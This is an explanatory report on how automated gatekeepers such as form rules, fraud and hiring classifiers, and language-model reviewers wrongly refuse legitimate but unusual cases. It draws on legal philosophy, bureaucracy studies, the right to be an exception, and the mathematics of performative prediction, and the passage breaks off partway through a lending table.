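# Automated gatekeepers that refuse legitimate but unanticipated cases

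## What automated gatekeepers are and how they refuse honest people

Automated gatekeepers are systems that admit, refuse or flag people, payments, posts or applications without a human deciding each case. They include web forms that reject surnames with apostrophes, and the software that banks use to screen card payments, employers to sort job applications, social media companies to remove posts, and welfare agencies to work out who qualifies for a benefit. People set the rules, or supply the examples from which the system derives them, before most of the cases arrive.

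Gatekeepers let through some cases that the institution wanted to stop. They also make false refusals, which means they refuse cases that the institution's own purpose or policy would have admitted.

### Three forms of gatekeeper

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, sort automation by where its rules come from. Software can apply rules that people wrote, imitate past human judgements, or derive from data a rule that predicts some outcome. How the system reaches its decision matters more to the person being judged, and the main forms are the fixed rule, the trained classifier and the language-model reviewer.

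A hypothetical applicant illustrates the difference. A ski resort that is open from December through April has hired her six winters in a row to run its payroll. She now wants a year-round job as a payroll clerk. The employer asks for two years' experience, and she has thirty months. The employer also wants to avoid people whose skills have gone stale from too long away from the work, but hers have not.

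A fixed rule is a condition that a programmer writes down and a computer checks. The simplest kind limits which characters a form field accepts. The box for a job's end date accepts only eight digits, so the applicant cannot type "returns each December" and enters six separate jobs instead. Another rule then calculates the gap between each end date and the next start date, and rejects the application if any gap exceeds six months. Her gaps are seven months, so her application is rejected before anyone reads it. She could have got past this rule by falsely entering one unbroken job of six years.

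Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that half of US companies filter out applicants who have an employment gap of more than six months or have not worked in the last six months. He also told WorkingNation that such yes-or-no tests add up. One excludes people with a felony conviction and another excludes people with a gap, he said, and together they remove many nearly qualified applicants whom no human has assessed.

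A trained classifier is a statistical model that turns each case into a score. The employer, or its software supplier, collects thousands of past applications and labels each with its outcome, such as whether a recruiter invited the person to interview or whether the person stayed a year. Every application becomes a row of numbers, such as years of experience, number of jobs, average length of a job and longest gap. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible on average. The model gives each new applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the employer picks a threshold *t*. If *s* is at least *t*, the application goes forward.

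The payroll clerk's row shows six jobs in six years, with an average length of five months. Most rows like that in the past data belonged to people who had quit early, so the model scores her 0.35, below the threshold of 0.5. No column records that the same employer kept taking her back, so the model cannot distinguish her from someone who cannot hold a job. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, call this partial observability. Their example is a computer science department that admits graduate students on their major and grades alone, so it may turn away qualified people who majored in something else and learned the subject at work.

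This outcome depends on what the designers chose to measure. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a matching system that ignores when candidates worked and whether they had gaps in employment. An unusual career therefore only adds skills and jobs that might match the vacancy, although a recruiter or client can still hold it against the candidate later.

A language-model reviewer is a language model that an institution gives a written policy and a case, and asks for a decision or recommendation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of a model for moderating content, explains how this differs from a classifier. A classifier infers a boundary from labelled examples, without access to the policy. A reviewer receives the policy with each case, so an institution can change the policy by rewriting it, without retraining the model.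 The reviewer needs more time and computing power, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

Suppose the policy is "no unexplained gap of more than six months", and the applicant's résumé states that she works winter seasons and returns each year. A capable model will probably accept this as an explanation for the gaps. If the policy is instead "no gap of more than six months", the model could admit her only by setting the requirement aside, however well it interprets her résumé. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) distinguishes recognising that an unfamiliar account satisfies a requirement, which is a matter of evaluation, from waiving the requirement, which is an exercise of authority that an employer may reserve for a senior administrator.

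Thresholds also return when the employer asks the model for a score out of 100. Roy and colleagues had four open-weight models assess 210 résumés, then looked for the cut-off score that best reproduced each model's own shortlist-or-reject decisions. The cut-off was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. A score of 65 therefore means acceptance with one model and rejection with another, and an employer that changes models but keeps its cut-off will change who gets through without changing its policy.

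Institutions often chain these forms. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for its slower reviewer to examine. Chaining saves money, but an employer that first filters out applicants with six-month employment gaps can reject seasonal workers before a language model, which would interpret their work history better, reviews them.

### Why institutions use them

The most obvious reason for automating these decisions is volume. Recruiters sometimes face tens of thousands of résumés, according to *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), and *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions firms that screen hundreds of thousands for a single posting. Card payments leave no time for human review because the fraud score has to arrive while the customer waits at the checkout, as Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* explains.

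The cost of screening rises with the number of applications. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites a 2024 simulation in which a language-model system screened résumés 11 times faster than people did. That speed doesn't show that the system chose well, but human recruiters are often rushed, and *AutoScreen-FW* points out that recruiters short of time overlook highly qualified people too.

Consistency is also a serious argument for automated gatekeepers. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that institutions adopted formal rules partly to protect people from officials who decide inconsistently, and that software applies a rule the same way every time. In many head-to-head comparisons on fixed tasks, statistical models have been more accurate than experts. Language models can also do well on straightforward comparisons. Castleman and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which one candidate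 had all the relevant qualifications of the other and up to three more. The larger models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, picked the better candidate in more than 90% of pairs, and most of their errors were refusals to choose. But consistency doesn't help the payroll clerk, because a rule that misjudges her once will misjudge her every time she tries.

Wrongly admitted cases also do harm. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes account-opening fraud, in which someone applies under a stolen or fabricated identity, receives an account with a line of credit, spends all the credit and disappears, leaving the bank with the loss. If a bank's detection rate falls by a few percentage points, it can lose millions. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (2026) acknowledges that fraud detection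 reduces losses and investigation work but can also block legitimate applicants, perhaps some groups more than others.

### Thresholds and error rates

In any system that compares a score with a threshold, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A bank that refuses payments at a lower level of suspicion stops more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. The number of honest customers it blocks depends heavily on how rare fraud is.

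A bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its filter flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones, and the bank refuses every flagged payment.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Let through | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 payments refused, 9,990, or about 92%, were honest. This happens even though the filter stops 90% of frauds and refuses only 1% of honest payments, because there are 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. Stripe does a similar calculation for its customers and gets ten honest payments refused for every fraud.

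Whether the bank should worry about refusing honest payments depends on what each error costs it. It refuses about 11 honest payments for each fraud it stops. If a fraud costs the bank €500 and an honest refusal costs it €10 in lost business, the filter saves €450,000 and loses €99,900, so the bank will keep the filter. The inconvenience to the payers affects this calculation only if they take their business elsewhere.

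Now suppose 2% of the honest payments come from people in unusual circumstances, such as someone settling a relative's funeral bill from abroad in the middle of the night. If the filter flags 20% of these 19,980 payments, it wrongly refuses 3,996. The other 5,994 false refusals fall on the remaining 979,020 honest payments, a rate of about 0.6%, or 1 in 163. The unusual payers make 2% of the honest payments but receive 40% of the false refusals. A bank that watches only the average rate, which is still 1%, will not see this disparity.

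Real systems show the same pattern, with less extreme numbers. *Turning the Tables* presents artificial data modelled on a real bank's account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. Jesus and colleagues set the threshold so that the model refused 5% of honest applicants, in line with the limits clients typically impose. The best-performing models then flagged honest applicants aged over 50 at more than three times the rate of younger ones. In lending, where default is much more common than fraud, *CredWise* (2026) reports a model that flagged 22,091 loans from 2018 as likely defaults. Borrowers did not default on 16,342 of them (74%).

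Moving the threshold does not necessarily help the people at the margin. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses census records to study a screen that flags people who match a set number of attributes. Requiring seven matches instead of three reduced false alerts for both the most and the least exposed groups, but widened the gap between them from about 4-fold to 107-fold. Sometimes no suitable threshold exists. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud checks on AI agents that shop for people, set a target of refusing no more than 1% of honest sessions. The risk scores were discrete, and many honest sessions had the highest score. In two of three runs, the only threshold that kept refusals of honest sessions strictly below 1% would have refused no sessions at all.

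Institutions have some choice about who bears the errors. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) used more than 500,000 real account applications to select models for equal treatment of age groups as well as for fraud detection. The chosen models approved, on average, 411 more accounts a month for honest older applicants, but caught about 6% less fraud. The researchers could do this only because the bank had recorded everyone's age. No institution records which applicants are unusual in ways it did not anticipate, so nobody can calculate the 20% in the invented example.

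Rates also leave out what a refusal does to a person. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, warns that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to real outcomes. After a declined payment, one customer may use another card while another misses the rent. The rate also depends on whether people or payments are counted. Marchini (2018), in *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, put the share of consumers affected by wrongful fraud declines in 2017 at 6.7%.

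### Four reasons for a false refusal

A legitimate case can fail because the policy itself is too strict. If an employer decides to exclude everyone with a long employment gap, software that applies the rule correctly can turn away good candidates. In the 2021 report *Hidden Workers* by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, quoted in Bank Director's *The Applicant Blindspot*, 88% of employers agreed that their process removes qualified, high-skilled candidates because they don't match the exact criteria in the job description.

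An automated gatekeeper can also refuse an honest person because its data are wrong. A credit file may contain someone else's debt, or a program that extracts dates from résumés may turn 2021 into 2012. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that a borrower can point out such a mistake to a loan officer but may have no way to do so in an automated application.

Models also err on ordinary cases. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote résumés for 102 fictional candidates and had six small open models score them. Each candidate's résumé came in five styles with the same facts, and the differences included ones as ordinary as using paragraphs instead of bullet points. When only the presentation changed, 28.5% to 45.6% of the comparisons between two candidates came out differently. Some of those changes will have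 corrected an earlier mistake, so the figures measure instability, not error.

The remaining reason is that nobody foresaw the case. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount an assessment for a state-provided caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. The entry was literally accurate and the software worked, but the policy's writers could not have meant a missing foot to count as a healthy one. The case was unanticipated, meaning that it was unlike those the rule's writers imagined or the training data contained. This report is about such cases, and the other three reasons matter mainly because they are easily confused with this one.

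In principle, an unanticipated case can be told apart from a strict policy by asking the people who wrote the rule whether they want the case refused. The policy is strict if the employer looks at six winters of payroll work and still says no, but the case was unanticipated if the employer says nobody had thought of seasonal jobs.

Institutions seldom keep records that would allow anyone to apply this test afterwards. A log might contain a score, a threshold, a code such as "employment gap" and the word "refused", whichever of the four reasons applied. The score doesn't indicate whether the case was novel either. Alkhatib and Bernstein argue in *Street–Level Algorithms* (2019) that a classifier can be wrong with high confidence about something absent from its training data, such as a newly coined slur. A bank that turns an applicant away never learns whether that applicant was honest, a problem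 known as selective labels. Usually somebody reviews the case only if the refused person appeals. Published rates of false refusal therefore combine all four reasons and don't show how many of the people refused were people the designers had not imagined.

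## Why rules and trained models mishandle new cases: arguments from discretion

Legal philosophers and political scientists studied unanticipated cases long before computers made such decisions. They explained why written rules don't settle every case and what officials do when the rules fall short. The main conceptual argument against automated gatekeepers builds on their work. The argument is that a new case requires judgement at the moment of decision, while software applies a judgement somebody made earlier.

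### Rules that run out

The best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, used it in 1958 and in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles. It is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or aeroplanes, which share some features with the plain cases but lack others. Hart called this open texture and held that any general rule will prove indeterminate in some cases, however smoothly it works in ordinary ones.

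Hart argued that more careful drafting reduces open texture but can't remove it, because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of circumstances and so haven't fully decided what they want. His example is an electric toy car in a park that bans vehicles. The people who wrote the ban decided that quiet in the park mattered more than driving through it, but toy cars hadn't occurred to them, so they never decided whether quiet also mattered more than children's fun. Somebody has to make that choice when a child turns up with a toy car.

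This complicates the idea of a false refusal. If the payroll clerk asks the employer whether it meant to exclude seasonal workers, the employer may form a view only on hearing about the worker who was refused. In that case, the employer had not settled the question when she was refused.

Hart also described how people avoid making such choices. They pick out features of the plain cases and treat those features as decisive in every later case, whatever the consequences. This brings certainty by settling future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Hart was criticising a habit of lawyers, but a fixed rule in software has the same effect. A six-month limit on employment gaps decides every future case by the length of the gap, whatever caused it.

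H. L. A. Hart thought judgement should supplement rules rather than replace them everywhere, because people need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official. Every legal system balances that need against the need to leave some questions open. Rules work well where few circumstances would change anyone's mind, as with the ban on killing, or where having a rule matters more than what it requires, as with driving on one side of the road. Where circumstances vary more, lawmakers can set a standard such as "reasonable care" and leave the courts to apply it. By this reasoning, a web form can safely reject 31 February as a date of birth, but a limit on employment gaps is much riskier.

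The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to Hart with a harder case for his rule against vehicles in the park. Some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. As Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller was denying that a rule's wording can settle even apparently clear cases without reference to the rule's purpose.

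The payroll clerk's case is more like the truck's than the bicycle's. Her gaps are seven months and the limit is six, so the wording clearly applies to her. An employer that sent only borderline cases to a human would not send hers.

Schauer also recalls Hart's view that the legal realists, who stressed how uncertain law is, had generalised from difficult appeal cases. One of the realists, Karl Llewellyn, had already conceded that litigated cases are as untypical of disputes as sleeping sickness is of normal life. Well-publicised failures of automated gatekeepers are a similarly skewed sample. Hart's argument gives good reason to expect that any fixed rule will meet cases it does not fit, but no basis for estimating how many.

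### Officials who decide as they go

Most cases that a rule does not fit first reach a teacher, a police officer or a welfare worker, and few reach a judge. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) called these officials street-level bureaucrats. They deal with the public directly and have wide discretion, here meaning freedom to depart from the letter of a rule to serve its purpose. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines effectively become the policy they are supposed to carry out. For instance, if police officers never ticket drivers who are slightly over the limit, the real speed limit is higher than the one on the sign.

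Alkhatib and Bernstein extended this theory from government offices to software. They call systems that make decisions directly about people "street-level algorithms", and argue that these differ from officials in when they can change their criteria. Both start with a decision boundary, the line between the cases they admit and the cases they refuse. An official can recognize a strange case, consider the policy's purpose and redraw the boundary before deciding. A trained algorithm applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with high confidence. People adjust the system only after the decision, in response to a complaint or new training data.

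A recruiter interviewing the payroll clerk might ask about the gaps, learn that the same resort rehires her every winter, and conclude that the gap rule was not meant for people like her. The recruiter would admit her and remember the reasoning for the next seasonal worker. The classifier scores her 0.35 and refuses her. If she complains, someone investigates, and engineers retrain the model on cases like hers, a later applicant will benefit. Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that even systems that learn continually from rewards have this delay, because the reward follows the action.

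The first illustration is Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008 mothers protested against how Facebook treated photographs of them breastfeeding, and the company changed its policy to allow such pictures. Its moderators then had to decide whether a photograph counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't eating at that moment, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They debated each question as it arose, considering the reasons for each answer and its consequences. The algorithms Facebook later used to detect nudity removed several of the same kinds of photograph based on their training, without any such debate.

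The contrast between human moderators and algorithms is less sharp than Alkhatib and Bernstein make it. Facebook used human moderators, but it too learned only after making mistakes. It allowed breastfeeding pictures after it had acted against some and their owners had protested. Unlike the algorithm, though, the moderators could then handle follow-up questions without waiting for another protest.

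Their second case is YouTube, which used classifiers to check whether videos were suitable for advertising. Creators earned no advertising income from videos that failed. The classifiers labelled videos by transgender creators as sexually explicit. Some creators removed the word "transgender" from a video's title, changed nothing else, and found that the video then earned money normally. This shows that the classifiers were reacting to the word, although discussing gender identity isn't discussing sex. The same classifiers approved cartoons in which the children's character Peppa Pig was tortured at the dentist, and some violent cartoons reached YouTube's service for children.

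Alkhatib and Bernstein suggest that the training data did not reflect recent changes in public discussion of gender. They compare the classifiers to police officers who watch hundreds of thousands of new street performances a day and judge each one by the previous day's. Their explanation is plausible, but the one-word test cannot establish it. A classifier would behave the same way if the word had been common in its training data but mostly attached to sexual material. The fault would then be a misleading pattern in the data rather than the novelty of the videos.

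Their example from paid online work is closer to pure novelty. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, businesses pay people small sums for tasks such as transcribing audio. Software often judges the results by comparing each answer with other workers' answers or with one model answer. Suppose four of five workers label a photograph "bird" and the fifth writes "robin". A rule that pays for agreement leaves the most precise worker unpaid and damages their reputation on the site. A factory foreman could check whether an unusual piece of work met the need. The software can measure only how closely an answer resembles the others, so it cannot tell an original answer from a wrong one.

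### Why more data is not a cure

Collecting more examples can fix some errors, but only after somebody has thought of what to record. Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, describes the appeal of this approach: if extra data and more complex models could catch the exceptions, then treating people justly and predicting accurately would be the same project. If enough seasonal workers complain, the employer can add a column for returning to the same employer, which solves the payroll clerk's problem. But the next unanticipated applicant will need a different column.

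Past cases may also include nobody with a particular unusual combination of traits. Suppose six traits matter to a decision, and each occurs independently in one person in ten. One person in a million then has all six. A file of 100,000 past cases has about a 90% chance of containing nobody like that, and a file ten times as large would contain one on average. Alkhatib and Bernstein make this point without the arithmetic: for people at the margin, even a hundredfold increase in data may add only one relevant case. They add that culture changes, so some of the data a model needs today did not exist when its designers trained it. And businesses often use crowd workers precisely because nobody has done the task before, so there are no past examples to train on.

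Some data will never exist. Binns's examples are data on prisoners whom officials judged high-risk but released anyway, and on people with low credit scores who received loans. Selective labels leave the same gap in records of past decisions, no matter how many records are added.

Cen and Raghavan list four ways in which people become exceptions to a data-driven rule, and extra data affects each differently. One is sampling bias, where some kinds of people appear too rarely in the data. A medical condition that occurs once in a data set has almost no influence on a model trained to do well on average, and recruiting more patients with the condition would help. Another is limited model capacity, where the model is too simple for the pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. More data would not fix that, but a more flexible model might.

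Distribution shift occurs when a model is used in a setting unlike the one its training data came from. Cen and Raghavan's example is a model trained on American criminal cases and used in Britain. British data would help only once there was enough of it. Partial observability, the payroll clerk's problem, means that the model lacks information relevant to the decision. Millions of extra applications would not help her while the form has nowhere to record her employer's name for each season.

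### The right to be an exception

If exceptions are inevitable and nobody can list them in advance, an institution needs a way to treat people who might be exceptions. Cen and Raghavan propose a right to be an exception, under which a decision-maker may not presume that a data-driven rule suits a particular person, even if the rule is accurate on average. Before inflicting harm, the decision-maker must take enough care to rule out that the person is an exception, taking more care when the potential harm is greater.

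They break that duty down into individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. A loan rule that considers age, address and occupation is more individualised than one that considers only age and address. But extra detail can leave less evidence for a prediction. A model that compares a patient with similar past patients will find fewer of them if it also has to match the patient's height and weight in every year of life.

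Uncertainty comes in two kinds. More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's temperature improves if the forecaster knows today's. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that no information available at the time can remove. A student's future results, for example, depend partly on friends they haven't made yet and tutoring they haven't yet received. The more harm a decision could do, the less uncertainty is tolerable. Cen and Raghavan imagine an authority that has to decide at birth whether to confine a child for life as a future murderer. Even with every available fact, it could still know far too little to justify confinement. When little is at stake, a cursory check is enough.

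A person can invoke the right without proving a mistake, which makes it useful where refusals leave no record. A defendant jailed before trial can show that the judge relied on too little information or ignored how uncertain the prediction was, even though he can never show that he would have turned up to court. Cen and Raghavan use the example of a coin flip, which will produce the correct result for some people but should not be used to sentence a defendant. A decision-maker can also respect the right and still reach the wrong decision.

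They also sketch how a challenge might work, borrowing from American employment discrimination law. The person would first show that the decision-maker had neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The decision-maker could answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed others disproportionately, and the person could then propose a workable alternative. They argue that institutions can currently defend a bad decision about one person by citing good average accuracy, and that the right would shift the burden towards the institution.

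Cen and Raghavan want decision-makers to hold back when uncertainty is high, but as Alkhatib and Bernstein's work brings out, a classifier can be confidently wrong about a new case. If the institution measures uncertainty with the same model, the payroll clerk's refusal may look safe. Someone would have to look for signs of novelty outside the model's score, such as a free-text explanation that doesn't match any of the form's categories. Doing this for every applicant would use up much of the money that automation saves, so whether it is worthwhile depends largely on how serious the harm is. Cen and Raghavan leave the measurement of harm to other work.

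### The official in the comparison

Alkhatib and Bernstein describe a human official who notices that a case is new and reflects on the purpose of the policy. The officials Lipsky describes rarely have the chance to do this. He found that large classes, heavy caseloads and scarce resources keep them from giving people the individual attention they trained to give, so they sort people into types and treat them accordingly. At best these routines are fair and appropriate, but at worst, he wrote, officials give in to "favoritism, stereotyping, and routinizing". He argued that working conditions explain bias better than officials' backgrounds do.

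He is supported by Zacka's later fieldwork in *When the State Meets the Street*, which draws on eight months in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States. Staff there had to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful at once, often with a full waiting room. A caseworker who listened properly to one client's troubles kept the others waiting. Zacka argues that many officials cope by narrowing their idea of the job until they can live up to it, often without noticing. An official who sees the job as getting through the queue is unlikely to stop and redraw a boundary for a new case.

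Discretion also favours some people over others. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that officials have used their latitude to enforce racial segregation. They also note that women are less likely to ask for exceptions, so a teacher who waives requirements for anyone who asks may still treat women worse. *Racial Stereotypes Pervade Tenant Screening Processes* (2021), published by the National Low Income Housing Coalition, summarises a study in which researchers interviewed and observed 157 landlords in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington. These landlords did make exceptions, but applicants who wanted to be seen as good tenants often had to present themselves as exceptions to racial and ethnic stereotypes.

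The classifier is still open to criticism, because a tired caseworker may miss the unusual case nine times in ten, while a fixed boundary will miss it every time until someone changes it. But the objection does mean that an institution should compare the classifier with the officials it actually employs. Replacing a thoughtful official who has time to ask questions loses something that replacing an overworked or prejudiced one may not, and the theory can't settle which kind an office has.

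### Where discretion goes

Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, argue that automation moves discretion elsewhere, whereas the argument so far assumes that automation removes it. They rely on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state monopoly whose managers tried to govern everything in its factories by rule. Machine breakdowns were still unpredictable, and only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so these workers gained power over the factories beyond their formal authority. Crozier concluded that rigid rules shift discretion to the areas that remain uncertain.

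Pääkkönen and colleagues find the same thing in a system that allocated housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, which the political scientist Virginia Eubanks had investigated. Applicants answered a standard questionnaire, one algorithm ranked them by need and another matched them with vacancies. Staff could use judgement when filling in the questionnaire, though not in the ranking. Staff at different agencies recorded answers differently, and their judgements of the same applicants varied with the applicants' attitude and the staff's own ideas of how the system should work.

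Such leftover discretion can save a person with an unusual case from refusal. The payroll worker gets past the gap rule if a clerk enters her six winters as one continuing job, but not if the clerk enters them as six jobs. She may never learn that this was the decision that mattered. An official who examines only the ranking formula won't learn it either, because the formula treats everyone alike once the data are in.

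People can also exercise discretion earlier, when they write the rules. For a 2026 study described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon interviewed 88 people involved in leasing decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. Landlords of all kinds made exceptions, because insisting on spotless records would have left them with empty flats. Those who judged applicants individually could ask about a missed payment and accept a good explanation, while those who used screening algorithms made what Kiviat calls "systematic exceptions", each covering a whole category of people.

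According to Ari Waldman's review of the study in Jotwell (2026), landlords and screening companies overlooked a category of blemish if they could easily imagine an innocent story behind it and the software could separate it from other blemishes in the records. Medical debt was the standard example, since anyone's relative can fall ill. Landlords who used algorithms knew that some evicted tenants were blameless, but they had no rule that would admit those tenants without also admitting the worst ones, so they made no exception for past evictions. Landlords who considered applicants one by one sometimes forgave even a serious criminal record if the explanation persuaded them.

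These findings come from interviews, so they show how landlords reasoned, not how many applicants each method admitted. They still contradict a common version of the argument, that algorithms cannot make exceptions at all. A coded exception even has an advantage over a human one, because it covers everyone in the category, including people who would never have thought to plead their case. Its limit, which Hart identified, is that someone has to think of the category beforehand. The executives who do this know some kinds of misfortune much better than others.

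### Models that reason about the policy first

Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote that their theory would hold only as long as two assumptions did: that algorithms need feedback or further training before they can change their criteria, and that they will keep making confident mistakes about new cases. In 2019 they saw nothing in machine learning that challenged either assumption. They wrote that a system could take over an official's role only if it reflected on what is new about a case, and on the implications of its decision, before deciding.

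Language-model reviewers can now do a version of this. Before answering, they can reason about what a policy requirement is for and whether unfamiliar facts satisfy it. The claim that algorithms can adjust only after a decision is therefore no longer true in general, although it still holds for fixed rules and for classifiers with a fixed boundary. A later section covers experiments on how reliably reviewers use this ability.

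Reasoning about a policy does not give a reviewer facts that the form never collected or the authority to waive a requirement. A reviewer that considers each application separately can build up precedent, as Facebook's moderators did, only if the institution records the reviewer's interpretations and includes them with later cases.

Hart's second handicap, the unsettled aim, is harder to fix through engineering. Suppose the employer's policy explains that the gap rule exists to avoid stale skills. A reviewer can infer that six winters of payroll work have kept the clerk's skills fresh, and admit her. Now suppose the employer also wants people who will stay all year, but has never considered how to weigh that against experience. The reviewer cannot infer a preference that the employer has not formed. It has to make a choice, like the one about the toy car, and if it makes the same choice for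 every seasonal applicant, it will have set the employer's hiring policy on that question.

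## Mathematical models of predictions that change behaviour

So far the payroll clerk's work history has been a fixed set of facts that a gatekeeper judges well or badly. But real applicants find out what a system accepts and change what they do or what they report. The decision can also change the outcome being predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it thinks the borrower is likely to default. The higher payments then make default more likely.

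Researchers call predictions that change behaviour performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that performs an action, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. A performative prediction can bring about the outcome it predicts or prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies. A prediction that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

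### A model that changes its own data

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the population stays the same whatever model the institution uses. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. They write θ (theta) for the model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once the institution uses a model with those settings. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

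PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The settings appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the population on which the institution tests them.

Suppose an online marketplace predicts that an honest seller sends θ messages a week, and suspends accounts that send fewer than θ − 10. Honest sellers average 10 messages a week when nobody is judging them. Once they know that activity counts, they send half a message more for each message the marketplace expects, so their average becomes 10 + 0.5θ.

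The marketplace trains its first model on the old data and sets θ at 10. Sellers respond by averaging 15. Engineers notice the error and retrain the model, which now predicts 15, and sellers move to 17.5. Retraining continues in this way until the prediction settles at 20, where it matches the sellers' average of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

At that point the model would look accurate to an auditor who compared its predictions with messages, although it has doubled the behaviour it measures. To discover the doubling, the auditor would need records from before scoring began, or a group of sellers whom the marketplace had agreed not to score.

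An honest seller who restores pianos needs only six messages a week. She keeps her account under the first two models, which suspend accounts below 0 and below 5. The third suspends accounts below 7.5, so she loses her account even though she hasn't changed anything. Her case became unusual because other people adapted to the gatekeeper.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other available model would have a lower loss on the data that result from its use. Retraining a stable model on those data does not change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because an institution that uses one finds no reason to doubt it in the data it collects.

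### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε (epsilon) limits how far the data move when the settings move by one unit. The movement of the data is the average distance one would have to shift cases to turn the old population into the new one. In the marketplace ε is 0.5, because raising the prediction by one message raises everyone's behaviour by half a message.

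The other two symbols describe the loss function. γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from their best values, so a large γ means that one answer fits the data clearly better than the others. β (beta) measures how much the slope of the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. Training follows that slope, so a large β means that small changes in the data can change the settings a lot.

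For the squared error (θ − z)², the slope is 2(θ − z). It changes by 2 for each unit change in θ or in z, so γ and β are both 2 and their ratio is 1. The marketplace's retraining settles because ε = 0.5 is below this ratio. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 here, and the distance goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5. If each expected message led sellers to send 1.2 more, the predictions would go 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing.

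Perdomo and colleagues showed that the theorem needs all its assumptions by constructing cases in which one of them does not hold and retraining never settles. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below a half and 0 whenever it is above. A school could produce this pattern by giving extra help to every student whose predicted risk of failing exceeds 50%. If the help always works and students always fail without it, the students predicted to fail will pass. The next model then predicts low risk, the school withdraws the help, and the students fail, so the predictions keep alternating between high and low risk with each retraining.

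Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the earlier convergence results rest on smoothness assumptions that rule out common settings in which someone acts on a prediction only above or below a cut-off. Gatekeepers commonly use such cut-offs, so those results often do not cover them.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that kept retraining a credit-scoring model while applicants altered details such as their number of open credit lines. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. The simulation used real applicants' records but generated their responses with a formula, so it illustrates the theorem without testing whether borrowers behave that way.

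### Stable models and best models

In the marketplace, the stable prediction, 20, also has the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable prediction and the one with the lowest risk can differ, and the same arithmetic applies to loans.

A bank lends to two groups of equal size, A and B. If it predicted a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. Its predictions affect the interest rates it charges, so raising a group's prediction by one percentage point raises that group's actual repayment rate by a quarter of a point. The bank chooses how far apart to set its predictions for the two groups.

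| | Predicted repayment, A | Actual repayment, A | Predicted repayment, B | Actual repayment, B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 63.3% | 63.3% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 0.232 |
| Lowest-risk model | 70% | 65% | 30% | 35% | 0.230 |

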